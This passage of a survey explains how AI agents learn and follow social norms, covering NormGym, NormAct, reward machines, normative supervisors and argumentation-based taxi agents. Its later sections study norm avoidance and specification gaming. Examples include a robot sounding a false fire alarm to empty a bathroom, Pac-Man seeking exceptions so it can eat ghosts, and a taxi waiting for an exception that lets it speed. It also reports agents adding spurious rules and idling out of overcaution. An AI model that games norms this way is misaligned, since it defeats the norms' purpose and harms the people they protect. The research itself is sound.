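The final row corresponds to roughly four real norms out of thirteen accepted, and longer observation lowered precision. Some of the false norms came from coincidences in the environment. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. An agent with that belief might stand still when somebody needed to clean the river. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A rule that applies above 30% pollution also covers everything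 above 40%, but the learner updates each rule separately, so it does not detect that the first makes the second unnecessary.

The newcomer had the opposite problem with a real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner. By the end, it gave this norm a probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner in order to pay and often failed, and the newcomer treated these failures as evidence that the norm did not exist.

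Norms that apply only in narrow conditions are harder to learn by watching, because an observer has fewer chances to see them followed. In another experiment, newcomers replaced agents that died. A prohibition on overharvesting, which applied to everyone, survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tied to a role tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch, and agents that were unsure of an obligation sometimes stopped halfway through fulfilling it, so the next generation saw even less of it.

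The method also cannot distinguish useful norms from useless ones. Groups that followed all five norms earned more and kept more of their orchards alive than groups that followed none. But when three newcomers started without any norms and learned from one another, many of the rules they settled on were pointless, such as not moving while facing east.

### What a sanction adds

The agents in that study never punished anyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a sanction would be both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that use sanctions as evidence of norms. Each agent can see all the sanctions in the group, has a classifier that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved, and is motivated to punish what the group punishes. Shared norms emerged in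 groups of these agents.

How much an agent can learn from a sanction, or from its absence, depends on how reliably people object. Suppose the delivery robot thinks a norm against entering is 50% likely, and nobody ever complains about permitted behaviour. One complaint then proves that something was wrong. If people always complain about violations, one entry without a complaint proves that entering is allowed. But if they complain about only one violation in five, one entry without a complaint lowers the probability of the norm only to 44%, and after ten such entries it is still about 10%.

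Even after a clear complaint, the robot has to work out what it did wrong. Somebody who shouts at it in the bathroom may be objecting to the intrusion, the noise or the mud on its wheels. To find out which, the robot has to compare several incidents, preferably ones that are mostly other people's mistakes.

### Learning invented norms in NormGym

*NormGym* tests whether current language models can do this. Its norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot simply recall them from its training. Agents move around a grid that represents a café, a library or another public place, and a newcomer has to carry out a task there without breaking a norm that nobody has told it. There are 50 norms in four families:

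- Access (12 norms) limits where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure (11 norms) limits how or when an agent may act, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 norms) sets the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag from the counter.
- Allocation (11 norms) divides up shared resources. For example, at most one agent may be in a marked zone.

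The last example is the same norm as the occupied-bathroom one. An agent can follow an access norm by tracking only its own position, but to follow this one, it must also notice who else is in the zone.

The formal model is partially observable in a limited way. The newcomer sees the state $s_t$, which includes the other agents, but not the norm $n^*$, which stays fixed. For each agent $j$, the function $w_{n^*}^j$ is 1 if its latest move is permissible and 0 if not. A forbidden move is still physically possible, and triggers a public sanction:

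$$\omega_t^j=1-w_{n^*}^j(s_t,\mathbf a_t,s_{t+1}),\qquad R_t=R_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\omega_t$$

Here $\mathbf a_t$ contains all the agents' actions, and the second equation gives the newcomer's own reward. The task has two goals worth 10 each, and $\lambda$ is 20, so one violation cancels the reward for reaching both.

Each trial starts with 200 steps of learning in the café, among five to nine other agents. One of them ignores the norm, so there are sanctions to observe, and a red cross marks an offender for one step. After every step, the model records its current estimate of the norm and a confidence level. The researchers then freeze this estimate and test the model in six new episodes, three in the café with different positions and goals and three in an unfamiliar place. They arrange every episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without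 any violations.

| Agent | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, better of two networks | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
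| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Task success gives half a point for each goal. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success in the café more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty lies in working out the norm rather than following it. Opus 5 lost only four percentage points in a new place, which suggests that it had mostly learned the norm rather than the café's layout. It did best on access norms, at 69.4%, and worst on allocation norms, at 30.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol matched it on access norms but did worst on queues, at 20.8%.

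The human figure shows that the tasks are solvable, but not how well people usually do. Fifty people each tried two norms from a sample of 25, and the figure includes only the best result for each norm. With about four people per norm, the average must be lower unless everyone who tried the same norm did equally well.

To compare with reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties, the simpler of the two networks reached its goals in the café every time but usually broke the norm. With penalties for violations and collisions, its task success fell to 10.7%, while its joint success rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. It spent more than half its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the episodes it only waited. Waiting is a safe way to avoid a sanction of 20 when the agent has not worked out which moves are forbidden.

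### Why other agents' sanctions taught the models so little

The stronger models improved their beliefs quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped, even though they kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. They learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from anyone in a different group. It then saw other agents break this rule 173 times without a sanction. Because every violation in this world brought an immediate sanction, the first of these moves should have been enough to reject the rule. The model revised its belief only when it received a sanction itself.

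People reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally. Watching others is the better strategy when violations have serious consequences, because the newcomer doesn't suffer them for someone else's mistake.

Some of the models' bias towards their own sanctions may come from how the test presents sanctions. According to the appendix of *NormGym*, the prompt states in words when the newcomer is sanctioned, while other agents' sanctions appear as marks in the picture. A model that reads text more reliably than images would learn more from its own sanctions even if it gave both kinds equal weight. Describing all sanctions in words would help to test this explanation.

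The models do not simply copy what everyone else does. In a test on eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, all the other agents were given an irrelevant habit, such as always using the same exit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. But its final beliefs, like those of the other models, often contained rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules that Opus 5 stated, 43% were spurious, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case it correctly described the shape of a queue but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. The Bayesian learner in the orchard also accepted too many norms. Some overcaution makes sense here because following an unnecessary rule usually leads to a short detour, while missing a real one loses 20 points.

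A small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, was also trained in this skill, separately for each family. Training used 33 of the norms, and the other 17 were kept for testing. The best method combined two exercises, choosing a permissible action and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It raised joint success on the unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 test episodes). Training on judgement alone raised the model's judging accuracy from 53.4% to 79.9% but left its joint success at 0%. None of the exercises got the model to revise its beliefs much after watching others. A larger model might gain more, since this one completed less than a quarter of its goals before training.

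Real communities would be harder in some respects, because the norms in *NormGym* never change during a trial, and sanctions are public, immediate and certain. But a real newcomer can usually ask somebody, and can expect most norms to serve a purpose.

### Norms that a model may already know

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about queues, privacy and dirty dishes, so they may not need to learn the norms of an ordinary home from scratch. They still have to recognize when a norm applies. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 simulated scenes, using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners. In each scene, the planner could reach an everyday goal by following a norm or breaking it, such as by crossing the road at the crossing or away from it. The instructions mentioned only the goal.

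| Help given | Goal reached | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 24.7% |
| A broad hint, such as "traffic rules" | Not averaged in the text | 43.9% |
| The rule itself | Not averaged in the text | 63.8% |

The planners clearly had some information about the norms already, because a two-word hint that named no rule made them follow one of the norms far more often. Without help, they never washed a dish after using it, and they stayed out of private rooms in 0.7% of trials. When they were given the rule, they stayed out in 71.3%. Stating the rule also increased failures in which the planner gave up the goal to follow the norm or broke the norm to reach the goal, from 6.8% of trials without help to 21.9%.

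Zhao and colleagues also tested two other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro. Five general norms retrieved from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A description of the relevant objects and people that mentioned no norms raised it to 67.1%. The planner seems to have had more trouble recognising which details mattered than knowing the norms. The comparison somewhat favours the descriptions, because a person had already picked out the relevant details, and nobody checked whether the retrieved norms suited the scene.

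*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an older test, appears to conflict with the later result, but its breakdown of errors is compatible with it. Models answered 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what to do next in first-person videos, often where norms conflict. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the viewer has to balance helping against staying safe. The best model chose both the right action and the right reason 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier and are probably out of date. More than 70% of the errors came from reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% from perception. A model can correctly perceive a closed door and a pair of shoes outside it, and still not realise that they affect whether it should go in.

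Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using a language model to supply the prior probabilities of norms, which a robot could then update with what it observes. If the delivery robot started with a 50% belief that people object to intrusions, instead of 5%, it would need to see only one person take the hall to pass the 95% threshold. Such a prior would be little help with a zigzag queue or a rule about even-numbered turns, and might slow the robot's learning. A Bayesian learner also can't learn a norm that is missing from its list of possibilities, however much it observes.

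## Which demands of norms does a context-dependent reward miss?

Most of the agents described so far treat a norm as a penalty that depends on the context. This works for the bathroom norm, but it is not enough for other norms. Some should hold however much the agent would gain by breaking them, and some depend on what the agent did earlier. When a norm does not apply, people may also need to know why, and they cannot learn this from a number alone.

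### Prohibitions and prices

Suppose the delivery robot has an urgent parcel, so its designer raises the penalty for each step from 1 to 5. If somebody is in the bathroom, the hall route now has a total reward of −25, while the bathroom route has −20, made up of −10 for the steps and −10 for the sanction. The robot therefore goes through the bathroom. The person inside has the same claim to privacy as before, but the reward function allows the benefit of taking fewer steps to outweigh the sanction.

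A penalty works as a prohibition only if it exceeds anything the agent could gain. Alcaraz points out that no penalty is sure to be large enough if rewards have no upper limit. He also considers multiplying the agent's reward by 0 whenever it breaks a norm. That would raise a negative reward to 0, and a second violation would bring no further penalty. Multiplying by a fraction instead would still leave a very high reward attractive.

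The usual reply is to keep violations out of the task reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates the agent's mission from its normative constraints, on the grounds that a single reward for both is hard to design. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its task reward subject to a limit $d$ on violations:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\text{task return}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi[\text{number of violations}]\le d$$

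With $d=0.01$, the robot may walk in on somebody once in a hundred trips on average, no matter how urgent its parcels are. The designer has to decide how often a violation is tolerable, which may be easier than deciding how many steps it is worth. However, the limit covers deliberate violations as well as accidents, so the robot could use up its allowance by knowingly walking in on people during the trips where this saves the most time.

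A lexicographic order is stricter. The agent first minimises violations and only then compares task rewards, so no task reward can outweigh a violation. (The Contextual Lexicographic MDP allows a different order in each context.) The drawback is that even a tiny risk of a violation outweighs any task reward. If there is one chance in a million that somebody will enter the bathroom before the robot gets there, the robot takes the hall, even if the hall is a mile long.

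For some norms, such as a parking rule with a small fine, an agent can acceptably weigh the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule. People sometimes have good reasons to break more serious norms too. An agent with a strict priority order cannot weigh those reasons itself, so its designer has to write them down as exceptions.

### Duties that depend on the past

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when an agent violates another obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to order more medicine. Such obligations are easy to miss in testing, because a well-trained agent rarely gets into the situations where they apply. The paper therefore forces its agent to make the wrong move and then checks whether the second obligation holds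 from there.

Suppose the delivery robot has a duty of this kind and must send an apology before it ends the trip if it has walked in on somebody. When the robot reaches its destination, its position and the bathroom's occupancy can be the same whether or not it disturbed anyone on the way. The reward $R(s,a,c)$ for ending the trip without an apology is then the same in both cases. The designer cannot include the disturbance in the context as Guo and colleagues define it, because the robot's own action caused it.

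The solution is to put memory into the state. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks relevant events and gives rewards accordingly. This one would do for the apology:

| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | Robot enters an occupied bathroom | Apology owed | −10 |
| Apology owed | Robot apologises | Nothing owed | 0 |
| Apology owed | Robot ends the trip | Finished | −5 |

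If no listed event occurs, the machine stays in the same state and adds nothing to the task reward. Let $u$ be the machine's state, $L$ the function that detects events, and $\delta$ the rule for the machine's next state. The agent then plans over pairs $(s,u)$, whose transitions are

$$T'\big((s,u),a,(s',u')\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if }u'=\delta\big(u,L(s,a,s')\big)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

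For the bathroom, $L$ also needs the context, because entering an empty room is not an intrusion. The result is an ordinary MDP again. A deadline works the same way, except that the machine needs a separate state for each number of steps left. Like other extra facts, this memory enlarges the state space.

Koprulu and Topcu (2023) combine reward machines with contexts in *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, an agent must go through a door, take a key from a box, open a second door and reach a goal, in that order. The context sets the positions of the doors. They point out that a contextual MDP alone cannot model this task, because the reward depends on what the agent has already done. The subtasks come in the same order in every context, so one machine is enough. Koprulu and Topcu report that their method reliably found optimal behaviour, even where existing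 methods made no meaningful progress. However, the agent received the machine in advance instead of learning it.

Instead of drawing the automaton, a designer can describe violations in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "after an intrusion, an apology follows before the trip ends". *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) does this with normative restraining bolts, which pair such a description with a numerical punishment. A bolt never rewards compliance, which matters for contrary-to-duty obligations. If the robot received 12 points for making each apology it owed, walking in on somebody and apologising would be worth −2 − 10 + 12 = 0. That is more than it would get for using an empty bathroom, so the robot would look for people to disturb.

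The researchers' account on Robohub, a robotics news site, lists three weaknesses of the first version: someone had to find the punishments by trial and error, the agent had to be retrained whenever the norms changed, and nothing guaranteed that the best policy would minimise violations. Neufeld et al. (2025) address all three in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. They treat each norm as a separate objective, rank the norms, use an algorithm to calculate the weights, and provide formal guarantees about minimising violations. This partly answers the objection that an agent can accept a penalty in exchange for a larger reward, since a penalty can act as a prohibition if an algorithm makes it large enough for the task. Neufeld et al. (2026) continue this work and argue that its advantage is that it links a precise, readable description of behaviour to a practical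 way of influencing the agent.

### Behaviour that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, which a reward function expresses if those policies are exactly the optimal ones. The other two are rankings of policies and rankings of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function works.

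In one example, an agent moves around a grid, and its state is its position. It may go left, right, up or down, but it must always go in the same direction, so there are four acceptable policies, one for each direction. If a reward function makes all four optimal from every square, then every move is optimal in every square. A policy that goes left in one square and up in the next is therefore also optimal, although it breaks the rule.

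According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a reward function can determine which actions are optimal in each state, but it cannot make the right action in one state depend on what the agent would do in another. Some conventions require this dependence. For example, a robot may be free to pass people on either the left or the right, as long as it does the same in every corridor.

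Such tasks do not seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward function for a task or reports that none exists.

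Abel and colleagues show that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. Context removes this limit if it identifies the environment, because $R(s,a,c)$ can then supply a different reward function for each. But context does not help with the grid. The reward could require the agent to go left when it rains and right when it is dry, but if all four directions are acceptable in the rain, the argument about mixing them still applies.

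History solves the grid problem. If the state records the agent's first move, the reward can subtract a point for every later move in a different direction. Still, the state with this memory belongs to another finite MDP, so the theorem applies to that MDP as well. For example, no reward can require the agent to choose the same first direction from every starting square, unless its memory also carries over from one run to the next. (Abel and colleagues leave history-based rewards to future work. These conclusions follow from treating the memory as part of the state.)

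Neither addition lets a reward require randomness. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* notes that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Suppose a waiter robot ought to draw lots when Ana and Ben ask for a drink at the same time. If serving Ana and serving Ben are both optimal, always serving Ana is optimal too. A reward that depended on history could make the robot alternate between them, but then each guest would know who was next.

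### Exceptions to exceptions

Drivers may not stop on the road. A taxi may stop to let a passenger in, but not if there is a parking space nearby. A designer can represent these rules in a reward function by listing every combination of facts and giving each its own penalty, but the list does not record which facts override others.

A learned activation score also doesn't show why a norm applies or doesn't. If the network gives the bathroom norm a score of 0.1, it may have detected that the room is empty, or that the person inside is calling for help. Even if the robot needs only the right score to act, after an accident an investigator would want to know which. Engineers can change one input at a time to find out what matters, for example by removing the call for help and seeing whether the score rises. This works for the cases they think to test, but it gives no general rule that somebody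 could check in advance.

Explicit rules make the reasons available. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses the example of a red light. Drivers may not proceed on red, but they may turn right if it is safe. To identify the second rule as an exception to the first, a program needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a definition of safety, for example that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Rules of the form "A counts as B" are called constitutive norms.

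Neufeld and co-workers built a normative supervisor, a separate program that reasons with such rules while the agent learns. For each state and action:

1. The supervisor translates what the agent observes into a list of facts.
2. It combines the facts with the norms, written in a logic in which a rule can hold until an exception defeats it.
3. A theorem prover works out whether the action is forbidden.
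4. If it is, the agent receives a punishment, which it tracks separately from its task reward.

The original 2021 version instead removed forbidden actions from the agent's options. If every action broke a norm, it allowed only those that did the least damage. Alcaraz objects that such a filter can approve an action that is legal now but makes a violation unavoidable later. An agent that learns from punishments can anticipate that violation.

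Neufeld tested the 2022 version on a simplified game of Pac-Man, where eating ghosts scores points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent and defined benevolence in a way that ruled out eating ghosts. The agent learned the same policy whether it combined the two objectives in a weighted sum or ranked them, and the method worked whatever the size of the punishment. This is evidence that a learner can follow an abstract norm through its definition, although earlier work had produced the same behaviour with a direct ban on eating ghosts.

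*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) also derives obligations from explicit rules. When obligations conflict, the agent uses an order over its reasons to choose between them, so the reward does not have to encode any trade-off.

### Arguments from several stakeholders

Neufeld's supervisor uses a single set of norms, but the people affected by a robot may disagree about when a norm applies. Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO, from his March 2026 thesis, lets these stakeholders argue about it through avatars. Each avatar lists the arguments its stakeholder considers relevant and which arguments defeat which others. In his main example, the stakeholders of a self-driving taxi are the taxi company and law enforcement.

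Suppose the taxi has stopped on a city street beside a nearly empty car park. The judge, the part of the program that detects violations, extracts facts from the state and finds the arguments they support. The company's argument that the vehicle is a taxi attacks the norm against stopping. Law enforcement's argument that there is parking nearby attacks the company's argument. The judge accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects the arguments that the accepted ones attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Here it accepts the parking argument and rejects the taxi argument, so the norm against stopping applies. The taxi has violated the norm and receives −1 on a separate violation signal.

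If two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders can settle the dispute. If it doesn't, the judge treats the norm as not applying. This default is risky because it lets the agent ignore a serious norm when a dispute about that norm is unresolved.

The agent learns two sets of Q-values, $Q_R$ for the task reward and $Q_V$ for violations. Alcaraz recommends not discounting $Q_V$ in tasks that are sure to end, so that a distant violation counts as much as an immediate one. With a customer waiting at the roadside near a parking space, the taxi might have these values:

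| Action | $Q_R$ | $Q_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

Under lexicographic selection, the agent keeps the actions with the highest $Q_V$, which are driving at 30 and driving at 50. It then takes the one with the higher $Q_R$, so it drives to the parking space at 50.

Alcaraz also proposes a near-lexicographic rule, δ-lexicographic selection, which keeps every action whose $Q_V$ is within $\delta$ of the best:

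$$A_\delta(s)=\{a: Q_V(s,a)\ge\max_{a'}Q_V(s,a')-\delta\}$$

The agent then takes the action in $A_\delta(s)$ with the highest $Q_R$. Suppose three actions have $Q_V$ values of 0, −0.2 and −1, and $Q_R$ values of 10, 15 and 20. Under the strict rule, the agent selects the first. With $\delta=0.3$, it selects the second, accepting a small risk of a violation for a higher reward. The margin also prevents the agent from rejecting a good action because of a tiny error in its learned values. But the agent applies the margin separately at each decision, so the rule does not limit the total number of violations over a trip.

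### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested both rules on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi earns a reward of 100 for picking up a passenger and driving to a building. Three norms prohibit driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. One passenger waits on the road and another at a parking spot, where the taxi loses 5 points for a pickup. Each agent trained for two million steps.

| Version | What is different | Result |
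|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic version | Reward of 77 out of a possible 79, no violations |
| Taxi-B | Time costs nothing until the taxi has a passenger | Reward of 140.5, the maximum, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | The speeding norm sometimes applies regardless of exceptions | The agent adapts and complies |
| Taxi-D | A short cut crosses the pavement | The strict agent avoids it, while the agent with $\delta=1$ takes it, for a higher reward and one violation |

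In Taxi-A, the taxi lost 2 points because it could tell the time only in blocks of five steps, so it did not know when morning was about to end and took a step back instead of collecting its passenger. In Taxi-B, the agent engaged in norm avoidance by waiting until evening, when an exception for late taxis let it speed. Taxi-C simulated a person who overrides the stakeholders' arguments with a probability of 10%.

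These results show that the parts of π-NoCCHIO work together in a small world. Alcaraz compared only two versions of his own agent, so we can't conclude from them that the arguments improve behaviour. A test against Neufeld's agent, or against one with a well-chosen penalty, would have been more informative.

The arguments do help explain what happened. After training, the company can remove the avatars from the taxi, which keeps the reasoning private. After an accident, investigators can reconnect them and see which norms applied and which arguments defeated the others. They would learn less about the taxi's choice among permitted actions, because that choice comes from $Q_R$, which is only a number.

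### Writing or mining the rules

Someone has to supply all these rules, and even the small taxi world, with three norms, needed ten constitutive norms and five attacks between arguments. Evaluating the arguments takes little work by comparison. Alcaraz's program took about 6 milliseconds to evaluate 2,000 arguments with 13,000 attacks between them.

Norm mining tries to extract norms automatically from behaviour, conversations or documents. Alcaraz reviewed the field and found methods for many kinds of data, but their output needs checking. For example, Norms Miner, a tool that searches bug reports from software projects, missed about a quarter of the norms (recall 0.74), and about a quarter of those it reported were wrong (precision 0.73). Dell'Anna and co-workers proved that finding even one conditional norm with a deadline that correctly sorts a set of observed behaviours is NP-complete,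 so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

Alcaraz's algorithm, ARIA, learns exceptions to a norm that the designer must already know. It uses records of what people did in various situations to search for a graph of arguments that predicts their decisions. Like inverse reinforcement learning, ARIA can mistake a common violation for an accepted exception. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) combines an agent's exploration with imitation of experts and states norms as readable rules with exceptions. Deane and Ray report that it reaches accurate norms sooner when it finds rules interactively.

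Mined rules can be as wrong as a learned reward, but a person can read them before the robot starts work and remove the bad ones. The effort is easiest to justify for norms that an authority has already written down, such as traffic law, and for norms where a mistake would be serious. Nobody is likely to write out every exception to everyday household rules, so a learned reward may be the only practical choice for those rules.

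## What if the agent misreads the context or can change it?

In the example so far, the delivery robot always knows whether the bathroom is occupied and cannot change that. But real sensors make mistakes, and a real robot can knock on the door or make enough noise to drive people out.

### Acting on an unreliable reading

With the usual penalty of 10, the robot should use the bathroom only if the probability $q$ that somebody is inside is below 3/10. For a penalty of $P$, the bathroom route is worth $-2-qP$ and the hall route is worth −5, so the limit is $3/P$. A penalty of 100 lowers the limit to 3/100, so the robot needs much better evidence that the bathroom is empty before it goes in.

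Suppose the robot's detector misses 10% of occupants and gives a false alarm in 5% of empty rooms. If the bathroom is occupied 20% of the time, 100 trips divide up as follows on average:

| Detector's report | Somebody inside | Nobody inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Occupied" | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| "Empty" | 2 | 76 | 78 |

After a report of "empty", the chance that somebody is inside is 2 in 78, or 2.6%. The robot should therefore enter if the penalty is 100 but not if it is 200, because at 200 it should enter only if that chance is below 1.5%. The decision changes at a penalty of about 117. The next table compares this robot with one that treats every report as true.

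| Penalty | Average reward if the robot weighs the risk | Average reward if it trusts the report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.86 | −2.86 |
| 100 | −4.66 | −4.66 |
| 200 | −5 | −6.66 |

A perfect detector would give −2.6 in every row. At a penalty of 200, the robot that weighs the risk always takes the hall, so this detector is useless to it, even though the detector's reports are correct on 94% of trips. The trusting robot would do better without the detector.

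The risk after an "empty" report also depends on how often the building's bathroom is occupied. If it is occupied 40% of the time, there is still a 6.6% chance that someone is inside when the same detector reports "empty", and a robot with a penalty of 100 should stay out.

A second reading can help. If the errors in the two readings are independent, two reports of "empty" reduce the risk to 0.3%. With a penalty of 200, looking again after a first "empty" is worth about −3.7 even if it takes a step, which is better than the hall. But the errors may not be independent, because the detector is likely to miss somebody behind a shower curtain both times.

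Guo and colleagues' model assumes the agent observes the context directly. Their weighted sum of reward functions could still handle uncertainty about the context, because if the norm's activation score equals $q$, the bathroom route is worth $-2-qP$. However, training does not ensure that the scores equal probabilities. The other version of their model uses only the reward function with the highest score, so it would ignore a 2.6% risk however large the penalty.

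### How much do errors matter in practice?

These calculations assume that the designer knows the detector's error rates. Much of the research on norms avoids the problem by giving the agent correct facts. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) assume a labelling function that lists what is true in each state. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for many real problems, and suggest that a separate program could supply the labels, for example by detecting objects in images. This separation is convenient for research, but if that program supplies wrong labels, the program that applies the norms will rely on them.

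They also warn that when some risk is unavoidable, an agent that ranks its norms strictly may neglect the lower ones as well as its task. They prefer a looser ranking, in which a large gain on a lower norm can outweigh a small loss on a higher one.

There is little direct evidence on what happens when an agent misreads the context. In the marathon simulation, Guo and colleagues trace the supply car's interruptions to moments when it mistook a runner who should be left alone for one who needed help. But the car received the correct context, so the mistake came from what it had learned about the context. The researchers did not vary the accuracy of the observations. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that a planner followed norms far more often once it had a description of the relevant objects and people.

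Even when the context is read correctly, it can change before the agent's move is complete. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), a supervisor filtered out Pac-Man's forbidden moves. One version of the rules prohibited eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only while they are scared, and they become scared when he swallows a power pellet. In one of 100 trial games, Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a pellet's square at the same moment. The ghost became scared and Pac-Man ate it, although the move had broken no rule when the supervisor approved it.

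The researchers added a rule against approaching such squares when a ghost was near. Over 100 games, Pac-Man then ate no blue ghosts and won 87 games instead of 94. That drop may be due to chance, because in later runs of 1,000 games, after more training, the win rate was about 90% with or without the rule. Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in any of those later runs.

Wider safety margins reduced wins much more. When eating either ghost was forbidden and the pellets' squares were off limits, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. When whole regions around the pellets were off limits, it lost every game because some of the food it needed was inside those regions. The supervisor could prevent violations this way, but the learner had not planned for the restrictions, so it sometimes kept recommending a blocked move while Pac-Man stood still.

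### Emptying the bathroom

If the robot has a reliable detector and an action that makes the occupant leave, with a reward of −1, it can empty the room and walk through. Its total is then −1 − 2 = −3, which is better than −5 for the hall.

The reward function does not account for how the robot gets the person out. The robot could knock politely and wait for an answer, or it could set off a false fire alarm. If both work in one step, each is worth −3, because $R(s,a,c)$ depends on whether the room is occupied, not on why it became free.

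A larger penalty for intruding does not reduce the robot's incentive to get the occupant out. The robot never enters an occupied room, so emptying the room gains it 3 points whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000, and it would sacrifice up to 3 points to do so.

Whether the robot has this incentive depends on how it plans. The agent of Guo and colleagues plans as if the current norm will stay in force, so it treats sounding the alarm as a wasted step. It expects that after the alarm the robot would still be at the fork with the hall as its best option, for a total of −6, so the robot takes the hall straight away. An agent that predicts the context with $P(c'|c)$ has no incentive to sound the alarm either. It can anticipate that people will leave, but in its model the robot's actions can't make them leave sooner.

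A planner over the augmented state can include the effect of its actions, so that $P(c'|c)$ becomes $P(c'|c,a)$. If the alarm always works,

$$Q^*\big((\text{fork, occupied}),\text{alarm}\big)=-1+Q^*\big((\text{fork, free}),\text{bathroom}\big)=-3$$

An agent that learns Q-values by trial and error can learn to change the context without a model. It only has to sound the alarm once by accident, see that the room is free and collect the higher return. This can happen even if the designer believes the robot can't control the context, because the robot learns from what actually follows its actions.

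So treating the context as outside the agent's control removes a reason to interfere with people, but it does not prevent interference. If the robot's motor is loud enough to drive people out of a room, Guo and colleagues' agent will see a free room at the next step and use it.

A designer can add a norm against false alarms, with a penalty of more than 2. But the robot might also shout, switch off the lights or block the water supply, and each would need its own norm. Prohibiting every action that affects the context would be simpler, but it would also rule out the polite knock, which many people would want.

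### Norm avoidance

The robot with the alarm follows the wording of its norm but defeats the norm's purpose. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) examines this behaviour in learning agents. Alcaraz develops the account in his thesis, where he reports observing the behaviour while testing π-NoCCHIO.

People also change the context they are in. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID lockdowns, partly because a dog gave its owner a reason to go out. Alcaraz doesn't think the law can or should stop this, since people may have a dog for whatever reason they like and can lie about the reason. He holds artificial agents to a higher standard because they have no such rights.

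In his main example, Pac-Man is forbidden to eat ghosts, except in self-defence when an orange ghost is next to it. Because eating ghosts scores points, Pac-Man has a reason to seek out orange ghosts and stand next to them, even though the exception is supposed to be a last resort.

Neufeld and colleagues saw something similar with a different exception. They told Pac-Man not to eat ghosts, but lifted the prohibition for the rest of the game once it had eaten one. The supervisor let Pac-Man eat the first ghost only when every available move would break the norm. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the norm 55 times, much more often than without the exception, and ate 97 ghosts. The researchers explain that eating more ghosts after the first brought more reward, so the learner learned to favour positions where it could not avoid eating one. They suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation.

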